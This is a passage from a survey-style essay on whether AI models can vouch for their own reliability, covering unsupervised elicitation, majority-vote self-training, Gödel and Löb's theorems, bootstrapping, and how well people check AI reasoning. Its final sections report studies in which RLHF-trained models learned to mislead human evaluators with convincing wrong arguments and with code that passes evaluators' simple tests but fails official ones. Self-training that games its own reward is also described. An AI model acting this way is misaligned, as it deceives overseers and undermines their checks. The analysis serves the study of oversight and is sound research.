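2. It picks another claim, or one that already has a label, and gives it the label with the highest probability given the others.
3. If the new label contradicts an old one, it tries every consistent way of labelling that pair and keeps the one with the highest U.
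4. It keeps the change if U has risen. If U has fallen by d, it keeps the change with probability e^(−d/T), where T shrinks as the search goes on.

Accepting some bad changes early on helps the search escape from poor starting labels. With Wen and colleagues' settings, a change that lowers U by 5 is accepted 61% of the time at the first step but only about 6% of the time at the hundredth. Even when Wen and colleagues started the search from labels that were all wrong, accuracy on one test fell only moderately. After the search, they train the pretrained model on the resulting labels.

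### Results with and without human labels

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on Llama 3.1 models with four tasks. In GSM8K, the model labels solutions to school mathematics problems as correct or incorrect. In TruthfulQA, it labels answers to questions about common misconceptions as true or false. In Alpaca, it picks the more helpful and harmless of two replies. In the last task, it is given two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and picks the man's.

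| Task | Trained on ICM labels | Trained on labels from outside | Contrast-consistent search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) | 67.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) | 63.0% |
| Alpaca | 68.0% | 65.5% (crowd workers' labels) | 53.0% |
| Author's gender | 79.7% | 80.5% (correct labels) | not tested |

Wen and colleagues estimated human accuracy on the blog task at 60% by having five annotators label a sample of 100 pairs. The annotators' labels were perfectly consistent, so consistency did not make people accurate either. On Alpaca, each training label came from one person, while each test label was the majority verdict of four people. ICM therefore predicted a group's judgement better than training on individual judgements did, but people still defined the right answer.

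The errors in ICM's labels did less harm than random ones. When Wen and colleagues randomly flipped enough correct labels to match ICM's accuracy, the models learned less from the resulting set. The researchers suspect that ICM's labels fit the model's existing concept of correctness better. If so, the remaining errors also fit that concept, and searching further for coherence would be unlikely to remove them.

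They also designed a task that ICM should fail. They imagined someone who loves poems about the sun, and counted a poem as better if it contained the word "sun". ICM did no better than chance, because coherence can only pick out a concept the model already has, and nothing in the model's training text connects that private preference with the quality of a poem.

In the most ambitious test, Wen and colleagues trained a complete chat assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. ICM labelled which reply was more helpful, harmless and honest in each of 5,000 pairs. The researchers used these labels to train a *reward model*, which scores replies, and then trained the assistant by reinforcement learning to earn high scores. They trained a second assistant the same way from high-quality human labels. A reward model based on the larger Claude 4 Opus gave the two assistants about equal scores on average.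 The assistant trained without human labels did better on chat and safety, and worse on mathematics and code. In a separate test of the reward models, the one based on Claude 4 Sonnet did worse on average with ICM labels than with the same number of human labels.

### How much of this is due to coherence?

Simpler methods achieve much of the same improvement. In *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) showed pretrained models a few randomly labelled examples before each question. This closed 53% to 93% of the gap between the models' unaided accuracy and their accuracy after many correctly labelled examples. A pretrained model continues text, so it may not treat a question as a true-or-false task, but even wrongly labelled examples show it what kind of answer to give. The researchers then used the model's own predictions as examples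 for the next round, removing contradictions each time, and closed 83% to 100% of the gap. They never optimised mutual predictability directly, though predicting labels from other labels probably increases it.

These results come from about 2,000 training examples per task. Training on correct labels improved accuracy by roughly another ten percentage points when the number of examples rose to about 30,000. The methods without labels mostly gained nothing from the extra data, and some fell to nearly chance accuracy. Shrivastava and colleagues think that small training runs mostly bring out what a model can already do, while larger ones also teach it something new. They did not test ICM itself on the larger sets.

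They had trouble reproducing ICM even on small ones. In their run on Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 examples. They would have needed correct labels to know when to stop. Other researchers told them of similar problems.

The TruthfulQA result has a more specific flaw. Wen and colleagues describe their rule for this test as "two different answers cannot both be True". According to Shrivastava and colleagues, the software instead required two answers to the same question to have the same label if their labels matched in the answer key, and different labels if they didn't. One question asks for the biggest city in Europe that doesn't host its national government, and the proposed answers include London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg. All four are wrong, so the rule forced them to have the same label. A model that knew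 London is a capital would then also label Saint Petersburg correctly without knowing anything about it. The 90.9% on TruthfulQA is therefore not evidence of what a model can do without labels, and GSM8K is the better example.

Although ICM is called "unsupervised", people also chose the tasks, described them in words such as "helpful" and "honest", and wrote the consistency rules. Without its consistency rule, ICM nearly always failed on Alpaca by giving every claim the same label. Wen and colleagues expect that developers using ICM would still need people to write an assistant's principles and check whether the model interprets them as intended.

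### Coherence as compression

Training without labels adds no new facts about the world, so any gain in accuracy needs explaining. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail et al., 2026) offers a theory that covers ICM and several related methods. It defines the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the whole set. That probability is the probability of the first answer, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. ICM's mutual predictability is closely related, but it conditions each label on all the others, not only the earlier ones.

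An efficient code needs about −log₂ p bits to record something that has probability p, so the most coherent set of answers is also the most compressible, meaning it has the shortest description. Qiu and colleagues illustrate this with sauces. Suppose a model assigns a 30% probability to someone having mayonnaise on both burgers and fries, and 17.5% to each of four other combinations, one of which is mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries. Mustard is more likely than mayonnaise on burgers (35% against 30%), and ketchup is more likely than mayonnaise on fries. Answering each question separately would therefore miss the most likely combination, mayonnaise on both, which takes 1.74 bits to record, compared with 2.51 for mustard and ketchup.

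To find coherent answers, the researchers repeatedly pick one question and sample a new answer to it, given the current answers to the others. With a small Llama model and 100 school mathematics problems, forty rounds raised accuracy from 24.9% to 35.6%. Accuracy averaged 45.9% in the best round of each run but fell afterwards, and identifying the best round requires the answer key. On new problems, accuracy rose from roughly 30% to 40%.

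Their main result, Theorem 5.5, shows which probabilities to use when measuring coherence. It assumes that the learner has many unlabelled questions and some correctly labelled ones. The learner chooses the set of answers that scores best on the labelled questions after subtracting a penalty that grows with the length of the set's description. The penalty discourages complicated sets of answers that fit the labelled questions by luck. The theorem guarantees a minimum accuracy for the chosen answers, which is highest when the probabilities used to set the penalty are closest to those of the process that generates the correct answers. Qiu and colleagues argue that a pretrained model is the best available approximation of that process because it has learned from the largest sample of it.

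The theorem's guarantee has important limits:

- It measures accuracy against the process that generated the data. If that process is people writing text, then an answer that agrees with a widespread misconception counts as accurate.
- It covers extremely unlucky samples and says little about ordinary ones. If δ is the chance that the guarantee fails, log₂(1/δ) must be much larger than the number of bits in the answers' description. For answers that take 100 bits, it might be 1,000. The guarantee then subtracts √(2,000/N) from the accuracy, which leaves nothing when N is 2,000 and still costs ten percentage points when N is 200,000.
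- It doesn't show that coherence works better than other penalties. Qiu and colleagues say so themselves and have not run the comparison.
- ICM uses no labelled questions of its own. That maximising coherence alone would have the same effect is a conjecture, for which the paper gives an informal argument.

Even so, the theory convincingly explains where the information comes from. The pretrained model absorbed people's knowledge from their text, and the search for coherence draws it out. This explains why ICM could judge mathematics but not recognise a stranger's love of sun poems. It also gives Qiu and colleagues a reply to the alternative-systems objection, that rival systems of belief can be equally coherent. A conspiracy theory may be perfectly coherent, but it conflicts with most of the training text, so the model gives it a low probability. They leave open whether this is always enough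 to single out one best system.

An experiment by Qiu and colleagues suggests that coherence can reveal errors that a model misses when it judges solutions directly. GPT-5 wrote honest solutions to hard mathematics problems and, when asked, wrong but convincing ones. A very small model gave the deceptive solutions higher probabilities when it judged them directly. But when the researchers measured how much solutions to related problems raised one another's probability, the honest ones scored higher. A false argument can't include facts that would expose it, so it fits less well with related work. Because GPT-5 was told to deceive, the researchers don't know whether the measure would detect a model that had learned to deceive.

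Qiu and colleagues also connect their theory with *reflective equilibrium*, a term from the philosopher John Rawls. In 1971, he described how people can adjust their general principles and their judgements about particular cases until the two no longer conflict. Someone who believes in innate human rights but accepts slavery, for example, has to give up one or the other. They regard the search for coherent answers as a mathematical version of this process that software can carry out. However, the need for consistency doesn't determine which belief to give up. A person might rely on experience or conscience to choose, whereas a language model relies on probabilities it learned from text.

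### Stress tests

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that the tests that made these methods look good were unusually easy in three respects: truth was the most prominent feature of the data, about half of the claims were true, and every claim had a definite answer. They built datasets without these advantages and tested a range of methods on them, including contrast-consistent search. In place of ICM, they used a method that needs less computation, feeding the model's predictions back to it as examples, because it had given similarly accurate labels.

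One experiment made something other than truth prominent by adding a line to mathematics problems saying that a professor endorsed one of two solutions, chosen at random. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than ten percentage points. Extra exclamation marks in one solution usually changed accuracy by less than five points, and a change of tense by less than two. Political leaning had a stronger effect. When the prompt asked whether politicians' statements were factually correct, nearly every method produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning more closely than their accuracy.

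Unbalanced data matter because someone looking for rare misconduct will have mostly innocent examples. Canavan and colleagues trained the methods on sequences of computer commands, 99% or 100% of them safe, and then tested how well they ranked safe sequences above malicious ones. The score was the chance that a randomly chosen safe sequence would rank above a randomly chosen malicious one, so guessing scores 0.5. No method that learned from these data scored above 0.75. A probe trained with correct labels on a different, much easier task, comparing the sizes of numbers, scored 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter one. On mathematics problems, however, training only on wrong solutions worked about as well as training on a balanced set, which surprised the researchers, while training only on correct solutions made the probes clearly worse.

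For the last challenge, they mixed mathematics with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method would give confident scores to the mathematics and middling scores to the opinions. They measured this as the share of the variation in scores that came from the mathematics, which would be 50% for a method that treated both kinds of claim alike and close to 100% for an ideal one. Every method without full supervision scored below 60%, including some that judged the mathematics well. So a high score from such a method may mean very little on a question the model can't answer.

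Canavan and colleagues tried two remedies. One combined many probes, hoping that at least some would track the truth. Some of these combinations were the only methods that tracked factual accuracy more closely than politics. The other remedy trained a single probe both for consistency and on the easy labelled task. Both remedies helped in some cases, but neither was reliable. They warn that such failures could go unnoticed in practice, because people would use these methods where they have no correct labels to check the results against.

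### Majority vote as a reward

Developers can also train a model on its agreement with itself. *TTRL* (2025), short for test-time reinforcement learning, has a model answer each question many times. It treats the most common answer as correct, giving a reward of 1 to every answer that matches it and 0 to the rest. The trained models were more accurate than the majority votes of the original models, and nearly as accurate as models trained on the correct answers.

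*Label-free steering* (2026) proves that if the correct answer is more frequent than its nearest rival by a margin Δ, the majority of G answers is wrong with probability at most (K − 1)e^(−GΔ²/2), where K is the number of possible answers. For example, if a model answers a four-option question correctly half the time and gives no other answer more than 20% of the time, the majority of a hundred answers will be wrong at most 3.3% of the time. But if the model gives a wrong answer half the time instead, the majority will nearly always be wrong, and rewarding the model for agreeing with it will make that answer more frequent. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) calls this effect sharpening: such rewards exaggerate the model's initial preferences, which helps where its confidence matched its accuracy and does harm otherwise.

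Sharpening alone doesn't explain how a model can overtake its own majority votes, but *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, 2026) offers an explanation. All questions share the same weights, and in a typical training step a question's own reward accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it. The other questions in the batch account for the rest. If the wrong votes on different questions push the weights in unrelated directions, they cancel out, while the right votes reinforce one another. Wilson measured this in five models and found that the errors were as unrelated as random rewards would be. This is C. I. Lewis's argument about witnesses in another form, since the wrong votes do little damage only because they don't agree on a direction. Training on votes matched training on correct answers at each point Wilson examined, but models trained on correct answers still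 ended up ahead.

Over a long training run, a model's wrong answers can become more consistent with one another. Shafayat and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, found that training on agreement at first worked as well as training on correct answers. Later, the models could learn to give more consistent answers without being right, and their performance could collapse. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) documents an extreme case in which a small Qwen model learned to answer "1" to almost every mathematics problem. Its average reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996 while its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%, roughly the share of problems whose answer is 1.

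Researchers recognised the collapse by comparing the answers with ground truth. A developer without an answer key would have seen only a rising reward and nearly unanimous answers. Researchers also used outside checks to establish the successes. The accuracy figures for contrast-consistent search, ICM and training on majority votes come from answer keys or human judgements, and a separate reward model scored the Claude assistant.

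Some proposed remedies add no outside information. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) rewards an answer only if agreement is strong, and *Don't Peek at the Answer* stops the reward from acting directly on the words of the final answer, so that it changes only the reasoning. Shafayat and colleagues suggest stopping training early or starting with easier problems. Other remedies rely on outside checks or labels. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) checks answers with external tools, which can reject a wrong answer even when it is the most common one. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) identifies wrong majority labels as the main cause of collapse and obtains correct labels for a few chosen questions. Labeling helped most on questions where the correct answer would change the training signal most, and training on these questions alone still produced large gains.

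The two groups of remedies address different errors. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish errors caused by an unrepresentative sample of answers from errors in the model's usual answer. Their method reduces the harm from unrepresentative samples by making smaller changes to the model where the vote seems unreliable. It matched or beat the best rival in 24 of 30 comparisons. They conclude that, without outside supervision, nobody can in general identify the questions on which a model's usual answer is wrong.

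## Can any reasoner certify its own reliability?

Majority votes cannot reveal the errors a model usually makes, but this could be a weakness of that one method. Logicians and philosophers have asked more generally whether any reasoner, however capable, could establish its own reliability using only its own reasoning.

### Gödel's second theorem

The most exact answer concerns *formal systems*. A formal system consists of axioms and rules for deriving theorems from them, and a computer can check whether each step of a proof follows the rules. The standard example is Peano arithmetic, whose axioms cover adding and multiplying whole numbers and include induction. A system is *consistent* if it never proves both a statement and its negation. An inconsistent system proves every statement, so a proof in it gives no reason to believe the statement proved.

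In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed that no consistent formal system with enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* outlines the argument. Gödel gave every formula and every proof a code number, which turns "x is a proof of y" into a statement about numbers. He then constructed a sentence G for which the system can prove "G is true exactly if G has no proof in this system". If the system proved G, it could also prove that G has a proof, and therefore not-G, so it would be inconsistent. A consistent system therefore can't prove G. The system can carry out this argument about itself, so it proves "if this system is consistent, then G". If it also proved its own consistency, it would prove G, which no consistent system can do.

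Such a proof would have been poor evidence anyway, because an inconsistent system proves everything, including its own consistency. In the eighteenth century, the philosopher Thomas Reid made a similar point about people. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* recounts that he thought it ridiculous to find out whether a man is honest by asking him, since an honest man and a dishonest one will both say yes.

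Gödel's theorem still allows a proof that a system is consistent, but the proof needs an assumption from outside the system. In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen proved that Peano arithmetic is consistent, using a form of induction that Peano arithmetic can't prove. Anyone who doubts such an assumption will want a proof of it too, which leads back to the regress problem. Gödel's theorem also has exceptions, such as arithmetic with addition but no multiplication, which is too weak for his construction. The theorem doesn't directly limit what a language model can learn about its own accuracy, because a model doesn't derive its answers from fixed axioms and so isn't a formal system. It does show that flawless logic would not be enough for a reasoner to certify itself.

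Changing the definition of provability can get around the theorem, but it weakens what a consistency proof shows. In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser introduced, for another purpose, a definition under which a proof of a statement counts only if no proof of its negation has a smaller code number. Peano arithmetic can prove that 0 = 1 has no proof in this sense. The statement 0 ≠ 1 has a proof with some code number n, so a proof of 0 = 1 with a larger number wouldn't count, and the system can check all the smaller numbers one by one. This establishes only that no proof of 0 = 1 appears among the first n codes.

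### Consistent but wrong

Even guaranteed consistency would not ensure *soundness*, the property of proving only true statements. For example, we can add the axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" to Peano arithmetic. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, the new axiom is false, but the enlarged system is still consistent. If the axiom led to a contradiction, Peano arithmetic could prove the axiom false and so prove its own consistency, which is impossible. The logician Robert Solovay's *PA is consistent* (2004) gives this system as an example of a consistent theory that proves a falsehood.

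The false axiom amounts to the claim that some number is the code of a proof of 0 = 1. The system can prove for each of 0, 1, 2 and so on that it isn't the code, but no finite number of these proofs contradicts the claim that such a number exists.

*The consistency of inconsistency claims* (2016), an essay published by Oxford University Press, points out that the enlarged system proves that it is inconsistent, although it is consistent. This is because it proves that Peano arithmetic contains a contradiction, and it includes all of Peano arithmetic. Adding the true statement that the enlarged system is consistent would create a real contradiction, while adding the false statement that it is inconsistent would not. A reasoner who started from these axioms and accepted only what fitted them would therefore reject the true statement that the axioms are consistent.

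Consistency does guarantee truth when a system with basic arithmetic proves that every whole number passes a test a computer can carry out. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is an example. If it is false, some even number is a counterexample, and the system can prove this by checking every pair of smaller primes. A system that also proved the conjecture would contradict itself. Consistency is enough only because the system can already prove the correct result of every such calculation, so a false general claim must conflict with one of them. Consistency does not give the same guarantee for a claim that a number with some property exists, because no single calculation can refute that claim.

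### Löb's theorem and trust in a successor

To rely on its own proofs in general, a reasoner would need to know that its system is sound. A system of this kind can't define truth for its own language, so it can't state its soundness in one sentence. But for each statement A, it can state "if this system proves A, then A". In 1955 Martin Löb showed that a system can prove such a sentence only if it can already prove A. Peano arithmetic can prove "if Peano arithmetic proves 2 + 2 = 4, then 2 + 2 = 4", but only because it can prove 2 + 2 = 4. If Peano arithmetic can't prove Goldbach's conjecture, it also can't prove "if Peano arithmetic proves Goldbach's conjecture, then the conjecture is true". Gödel's second theorem is the special case in which A is 0 = 1.

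Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, showed that the limits on self-certification are a problem for an AI that builds its own successor. An agent that acts only after proving that the action is safe may want to build a more capable agent that follows the same rule and uses the same axioms. It can't predict everything its successor will do, so it has to argue in general terms that the successor will act only if it has proved the action safe, that whatever these axioms prove is true, and that the action will therefore be safe. Löb's theorem rules out the second step. The agent could approve a successor with weaker axioms that it can prove sound, but that successor could approve only a still weaker one. They called this the *Löbian obstacle*, and found technical ways around it but thought they had only partly solved the underlying puzzle.

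The obstacle applies to approval in advance. Once the successor has written out a proof of A, its builder can check each step and accept A on that basis. Under Löb's theorem, a reasoner can therefore check a copy's work, but it cannot prove a general guarantee that would make checking unnecessary.

This obstacle also applies only to agents that demand proof. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing that agents that reason with probabilities don't face it. Armstrong didn't show that such agents would keep their properties when they modified themselves, but the paper sketches some basic results of this kind for agents that choose the action with the best expected outcome.

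### Logical induction

Standard probability theory creates a problem for reasoning about mathematics, because if one statement implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first. The true value of the 87,653rd digit of π follows from basic arithmetic, so a perfectly coherent reasoner must be as sure of that digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2, even before calculating it.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) proposes a standard that a reasoner with limited time can meet. It treats the reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. Every day, the reasoner sets a price between $0 and $1 for a share in each mathematical statement. A share is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise. A separate program, the *deductive process*, publishes a growing list of proved statements. On day n, for example, it might list every theorem of Peano arithmetic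 with a proof of at most n characters. *Traders* are programs that buy and sell shares based on the prices. The time a trader takes to choose its strategy for day n can grow no faster than a fixed power of n.

A trader *exploits* the market if its possible losses stay within a fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever. A trader who buys one share a day gains 50 cents a day once the proof appears on the list. Traders can also profit from statements that nobody ever proves. If shares in A cost 20 cents and shares in B cost 30 cents, a trader can buy ten of each for $5 in total. Once "A or B" appears on the list, at least one must be true, so the shares are worth at least $10.

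A *logical inductor* is a sequence of prices that no such trader can exploit. This requirement is weaker than the Dutch book condition because it covers only bettors with limited computing time and rules out only profits that grow without limit.

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer can generate such prices for any deductive process. For any one trader, there are prices at which it doesn't want to trade. Their algorithm combines more and more traders into a single one and sets each day's prices so that this combined trader doesn't want to trade. This requires traders' orders to change smoothly as prices change. Otherwise, a trader could bet on the sentence "the price of this sentence is below 50 cents" by buying at any price below 50 cents and selling at any other, and it would profit whatever the price. If its orders change smoothly, there is a price between those at which it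 buys and those at which it sells where it does neither.

The theorem implies that the probability a logical inductor gives each statement settles over time. The final values are coherent, meaning that they obey the rules of probability, with theorems at 1 and contradictions at 0. Much of the learning happens before any proof arrives. For example, a slow program might always output 0, 1 or 2, although no single proof covers every input. The statement that it does so for input n is easy to write but takes a long time to prove. A logical inductor eventually learns the pattern and gives the nth statement a high probability by day n, perhaps long before the program would finish running.

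For each n, Peano arithmetic can prove that none of its proofs of n or fewer symbols ends in a contradiction, because there are only finitely many to check. By the same result, a logical inductor for Peano arithmetic comes to give these statements probabilities near 1. But it never becomes certain that Peano arithmetic is consistent, because its final probability for any statement the axioms neither prove nor refute lies strictly between 0 and 1. Garrabrant and colleagues note that no computable method with a coherent limit could become certain of every true general claim just by seeing more examples.

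A logical inductor also learns to defer to its later probabilities. Roughly, if it assumes that it will later give a statement a probability above 90%, it already gives the statement a probability of about 90% or more. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), by the same researchers, describes this as strong trust in one's own reasoning process. Löb's theorem doesn't forbid this trust, because it is based on learned probabilities rather than proof.

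These results don't provide a certificate usable in practice. They hold in the long run, and Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm impractical, with poor bounds on how long that takes. Garrabrant and colleagues also proved that if someone sets every price on day 23 to zero, the sequence of prices is still a logical inductor, because no trader can make an unlimited profit from one bad day. Being a logical inductor therefore guarantees nothing about the reasoner's beliefs on any particular day.

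The results also depend on the list of proved statements, which determines which bets pay off. Suppose the deductive process uses Peano arithmetic plus the false axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. This system is consistent, so the theorems about coherence and self-trust still apply, but the price of the false axiom rises to 1. The reasoner ends up coherent and confident in its future judgement, but permanently wrong about whether Peano arithmetic is consistent.

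### The driver who trusts her fuel gauge

Philosophers have found a similar problem in ordinary reasoning. In 2000 Jonathan Vogel described a driver called Roxanne, who trusts her fuel gauge without knowing whether it is reliable. When the gauge reads "full", she believes that the tank is full, and from the reading and this belief she concludes that the gauge is right on this occasion. After doing this many times, she infers that the gauge is reliable, although she has never checked the tank in any other way.

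Vogel called this *bootstrapping* and used it to attack *reliabilism*, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable enough process. In the story, the gauge happens to be very reliable, and so are Roxanne's eyesight and her use of induction. Every step therefore meets the reliabilist's standard. Titelbaum explains that this looks like a serious problem because Roxanne starts with no justification for believing her gauge is reliable and acquires it just by reading the gauge over and over.

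Roxanne's record is worthless as evidence because she would record a match every time even if the needle were stuck. Each match therefore leaves the odds that the gauge works unchanged.

Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that the problem affects more theories than reliabilism. Any theory that lets a source provide knowledge before a person knows the source is reliable makes knowledge of its reliability too easy to get. James Van Cleve doubted that coherentism avoids the problem, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports. Under coherentism, Roxanne's beliefs about the fuel and her belief in the gauge could become justified together, as parts of one system. Van Cleve objected that her reasoning could still be exactly the same as under reliabilism, with the only difference being when she gains the knowledge.

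One solution requires Roxanne to know the gauge is reliable before she can learn anything from it. This requirement is reasonable for a fuel gauge, which she can test with a dipstick, but applying it to all sources of belief would make knowledge impossible. She would have to know that her eyes were reliable before reading the dipstick, and she could learn that only from another source that needed checking first.

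Some self-checks are still informative. If Roxanne parks the car, reads the gauge five times in a minute and gets five very different answers, she has learned that the gauge is faulty. Alvin Goldman has suggested that people would notice if their vision were randomly unreliable, because it would give them many inconsistent beliefs. They might never notice if it were systematically wrong. Repeatedly sampling a language model may likewise reveal random errors but miss systematic ones. Douven and Kelp (2013), in *Proper bootstrapping*, therefore argue against rejecting all reasoning like Roxanne's and propose modest restrictions to exclude the objectionable cases.

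### Alston on epistemic circularity

In 1986 the philosopher William Alston raised this problem for human faculties. He counted a source of belief as reliable if it generally produces true beliefs in the situations people normally encounter, and he regarded a good track record as strong evidence of this. But compiling a track record for sense perception means checking whether past perceptual beliefs were true, which requires looking, listening or touching again. *Epistemology, Circularity in* describes the same difficulty for memory, induction and intuitive reason.

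Alston called this *epistemic circularity*. A person has to take the reliability of perception for granted to accept the argument's premises. The argument still isn't circular in the ordinary sense, because "perception is reliable" isn't one of those premises.

Alston thought that such an argument could still justify its conclusion. If perception is reliable, and a belief needs only a reliable source to be justified, then the premises are justified and the conclusion follows from them by induction. But crystal-ball gazing could pass the same test if it were reliable, so, as Alston acknowledged, the argument doesn't help someone who wants to know which sources to trust. *Why Worry about Epistemic Circularity?* argues that accepting these arguments creates even more serious problems than Alston realised.

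A circular argument doesn't help someone who has a real reason for doubt. A person who suspects her colour vision is faulty can't test it by looking at more colours, because she would be judging them with the same vision. Likewise, someone who doubts a model's answers can't resolve that doubt by asking the same model whether they are right.

### The parity argument

Alston's argument could also be used to answer those who want people to check AI. If people can't certify their own perception, memory and reasoning without circularity, human checkers are as uncertified as the systems they check, and it seems unfair to demand more of a machine.

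This reply works against anyone who demands a guarantee of reliability that takes nothing for granted, because people can't give one either. But two sources can both lack such a guarantee and still differ enormously in reliability. Alston (1992), in *The autonomy of religious experience*, used a parity argument to defend the view that experience of God supports beliefs about God much as sense perception supports beliefs about the physical world. A believer in crystal balls could try the same argument. Parity can show that a source is no worse off than perception in one respect, but not that the source is accurate.

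Alston's practical defence of perception is also hard to extend to machines. He argued that it is rational to keep using deeply rooted ways of forming beliefs, because abandoning them would be extremely difficult and we could not defend any replacement without circular reasoning. People can't stop using their senses while they check whether those senses are reliable, but they can decline to act on a chatbot's answer until somebody has tested it. Alston later gave up this defence, and critics of similar arguments point out that such arguments show only that trusting our faculties is practical, not that the faculties are accurate.

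Checking a machine is also much easier than certifying human knowledge as a whole. Roxanne can test her gauge with a dipstick even though she can't prove that her eyes are reliable. The test relies on her eyesight, which she has to trust anyway, but it doesn't rely on the gauge. Gentzen likewise used an assumption from outside Peano arithmetic in his proof, without claiming to put all of mathematics beyond doubt.

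A check is useful when it is unlikely to make the same mistakes as the reasoner it checks. Suppose a model makes 100 claims, of which ten are false, and a checker accepts 90% of the true claims and 20% of the false ones. It accepts 81 true claims and two false ones, so the error rate among accepted claims falls from 10% to about 2.4%. If the checker shares the model's mistakes and accepts 90% of the false claims as well, the error rate stays at 10%. This is a strong argument for independent checks, but the checker need not be human. People may share a model's mistakes, because it learned many of them from human writing, and a laboratory measurement can be more independent than a human reader.

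Another advantage people have over a model reviewing its own text is that contact with the world can expose their systematic errors. Someone who misjudges the height of a step will stumble, however well the mistake fits with their other beliefs. But a model that runs programs or controls laboratory equipment can also get results that contradict its expectations, so the advantage depends on how a particular system works. It also depends on what people are judging. A reader who approves a plausible argument about an unfamiliar chemical reaction gets no correction from the world unless somebody runs the reaction.

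The parity argument doesn't affect the case for human responsibility, because a person can answer for a result without having better judgement than the machine. But if a doctor prescribes a dose on a model's advice, holding the doctor responsible doesn't make the dose more likely to be right, and it doesn't require the doctor to check every step of the model's reasoning. Doctors already answer for decisions based on blood tests without working through the chemistry, and they can do so responsibly because other people have tested the instruments.

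## How well do people check AI reasoning by reading it?

A check is useful only if the checker rejects wrong answers more often than right ones. The case for human verification assumes that readers can do this. Researchers test this assumption by showing people AI answers already known to be right or wrong and counting how many wrong ones people accept.

### Training on human approval

Many developers train assistants with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which uses a reward model that has learned to predict people's ratings of replies. RLHF's weakness is that raters reward answers that look correct to them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how this affects people's ability to spot mistakes.

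In one task, a small Llama 2 model answered questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens, choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. Thirty-five readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, a small coding model wrote programs for difficult problems. Ten students had ten minutes to decide whether each program worked, and could write and run their own tests.

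For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two models. For programming, students in a pilot study usually judged a program by running two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available.

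| Task and source of reward | Readers' error rate before and after training | Wrong answers that readers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After the models were trained, people approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the models' answers, although they had barely become more accurate. In one case, readers were wrong more often than if they had guessed. People didn't put in less effort after the training. Readers used the full three minutes both before and after, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

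Before training, the model's wrong arguments were often easy to catch because they were inconsistent. One began by defending answer A and ended by defending B. After training, the arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and their invented or selectively quoted evidence was more convincing. Internal consistency therefore made these mistakes harder to find. Errors in the model's programs also became harder to find. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official tests. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the official tests but failed the evaluator's first one.

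The models were small even for 2024, and the readers had little time, so these error rates don't apply to an expert who spends a day on an answer from a current model. But any model rewarded for raters' approval can learn to exploit gaps between what they approve and what is true. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the model's wrong answers misled people far less often.

Later work supports parts of this account but doesn't repeat the test of human readers. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that RLHF raised the share of replies with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%, but also increased four kinds of misleading language, including unverified claims and *paltering* (misleading people with true statements). *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) offers a theory of a related fault. If raters prefer replies that accept a false premise in the question, the reward model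 learns to score agreement highly, and further training makes the language model agree more often.

### Questioning the model

Readers might do better if they could question the model. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested 192 people on four two-option questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants knew that the model, an OpenAI system from 2023, was right most of the time but not always, and its own answer was right on three of each person's four questions. The researchers suggested ways to cross-examine it, such as asking for specific facts before asking for an answer.

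Participants were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% after talking to the model. They would have scored 75% by always accepting its answer. The published figures imply approximately the following counts:

| | Model's answer right | Model's answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Participant agreed with it | 473 | 120 |
| Participant disagreed with it | 103 | 72 |

The participants caught 72 of the model's 192 mistakes, but they also rejected about 103 correct answers. Models also reject correct answers when they review their own work.

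Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. When the model was wrong, they were right more often than the other participants, but their overall accuracy was not clearly higher (73% against 69%). In a second study, participants checked long answers by searching online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

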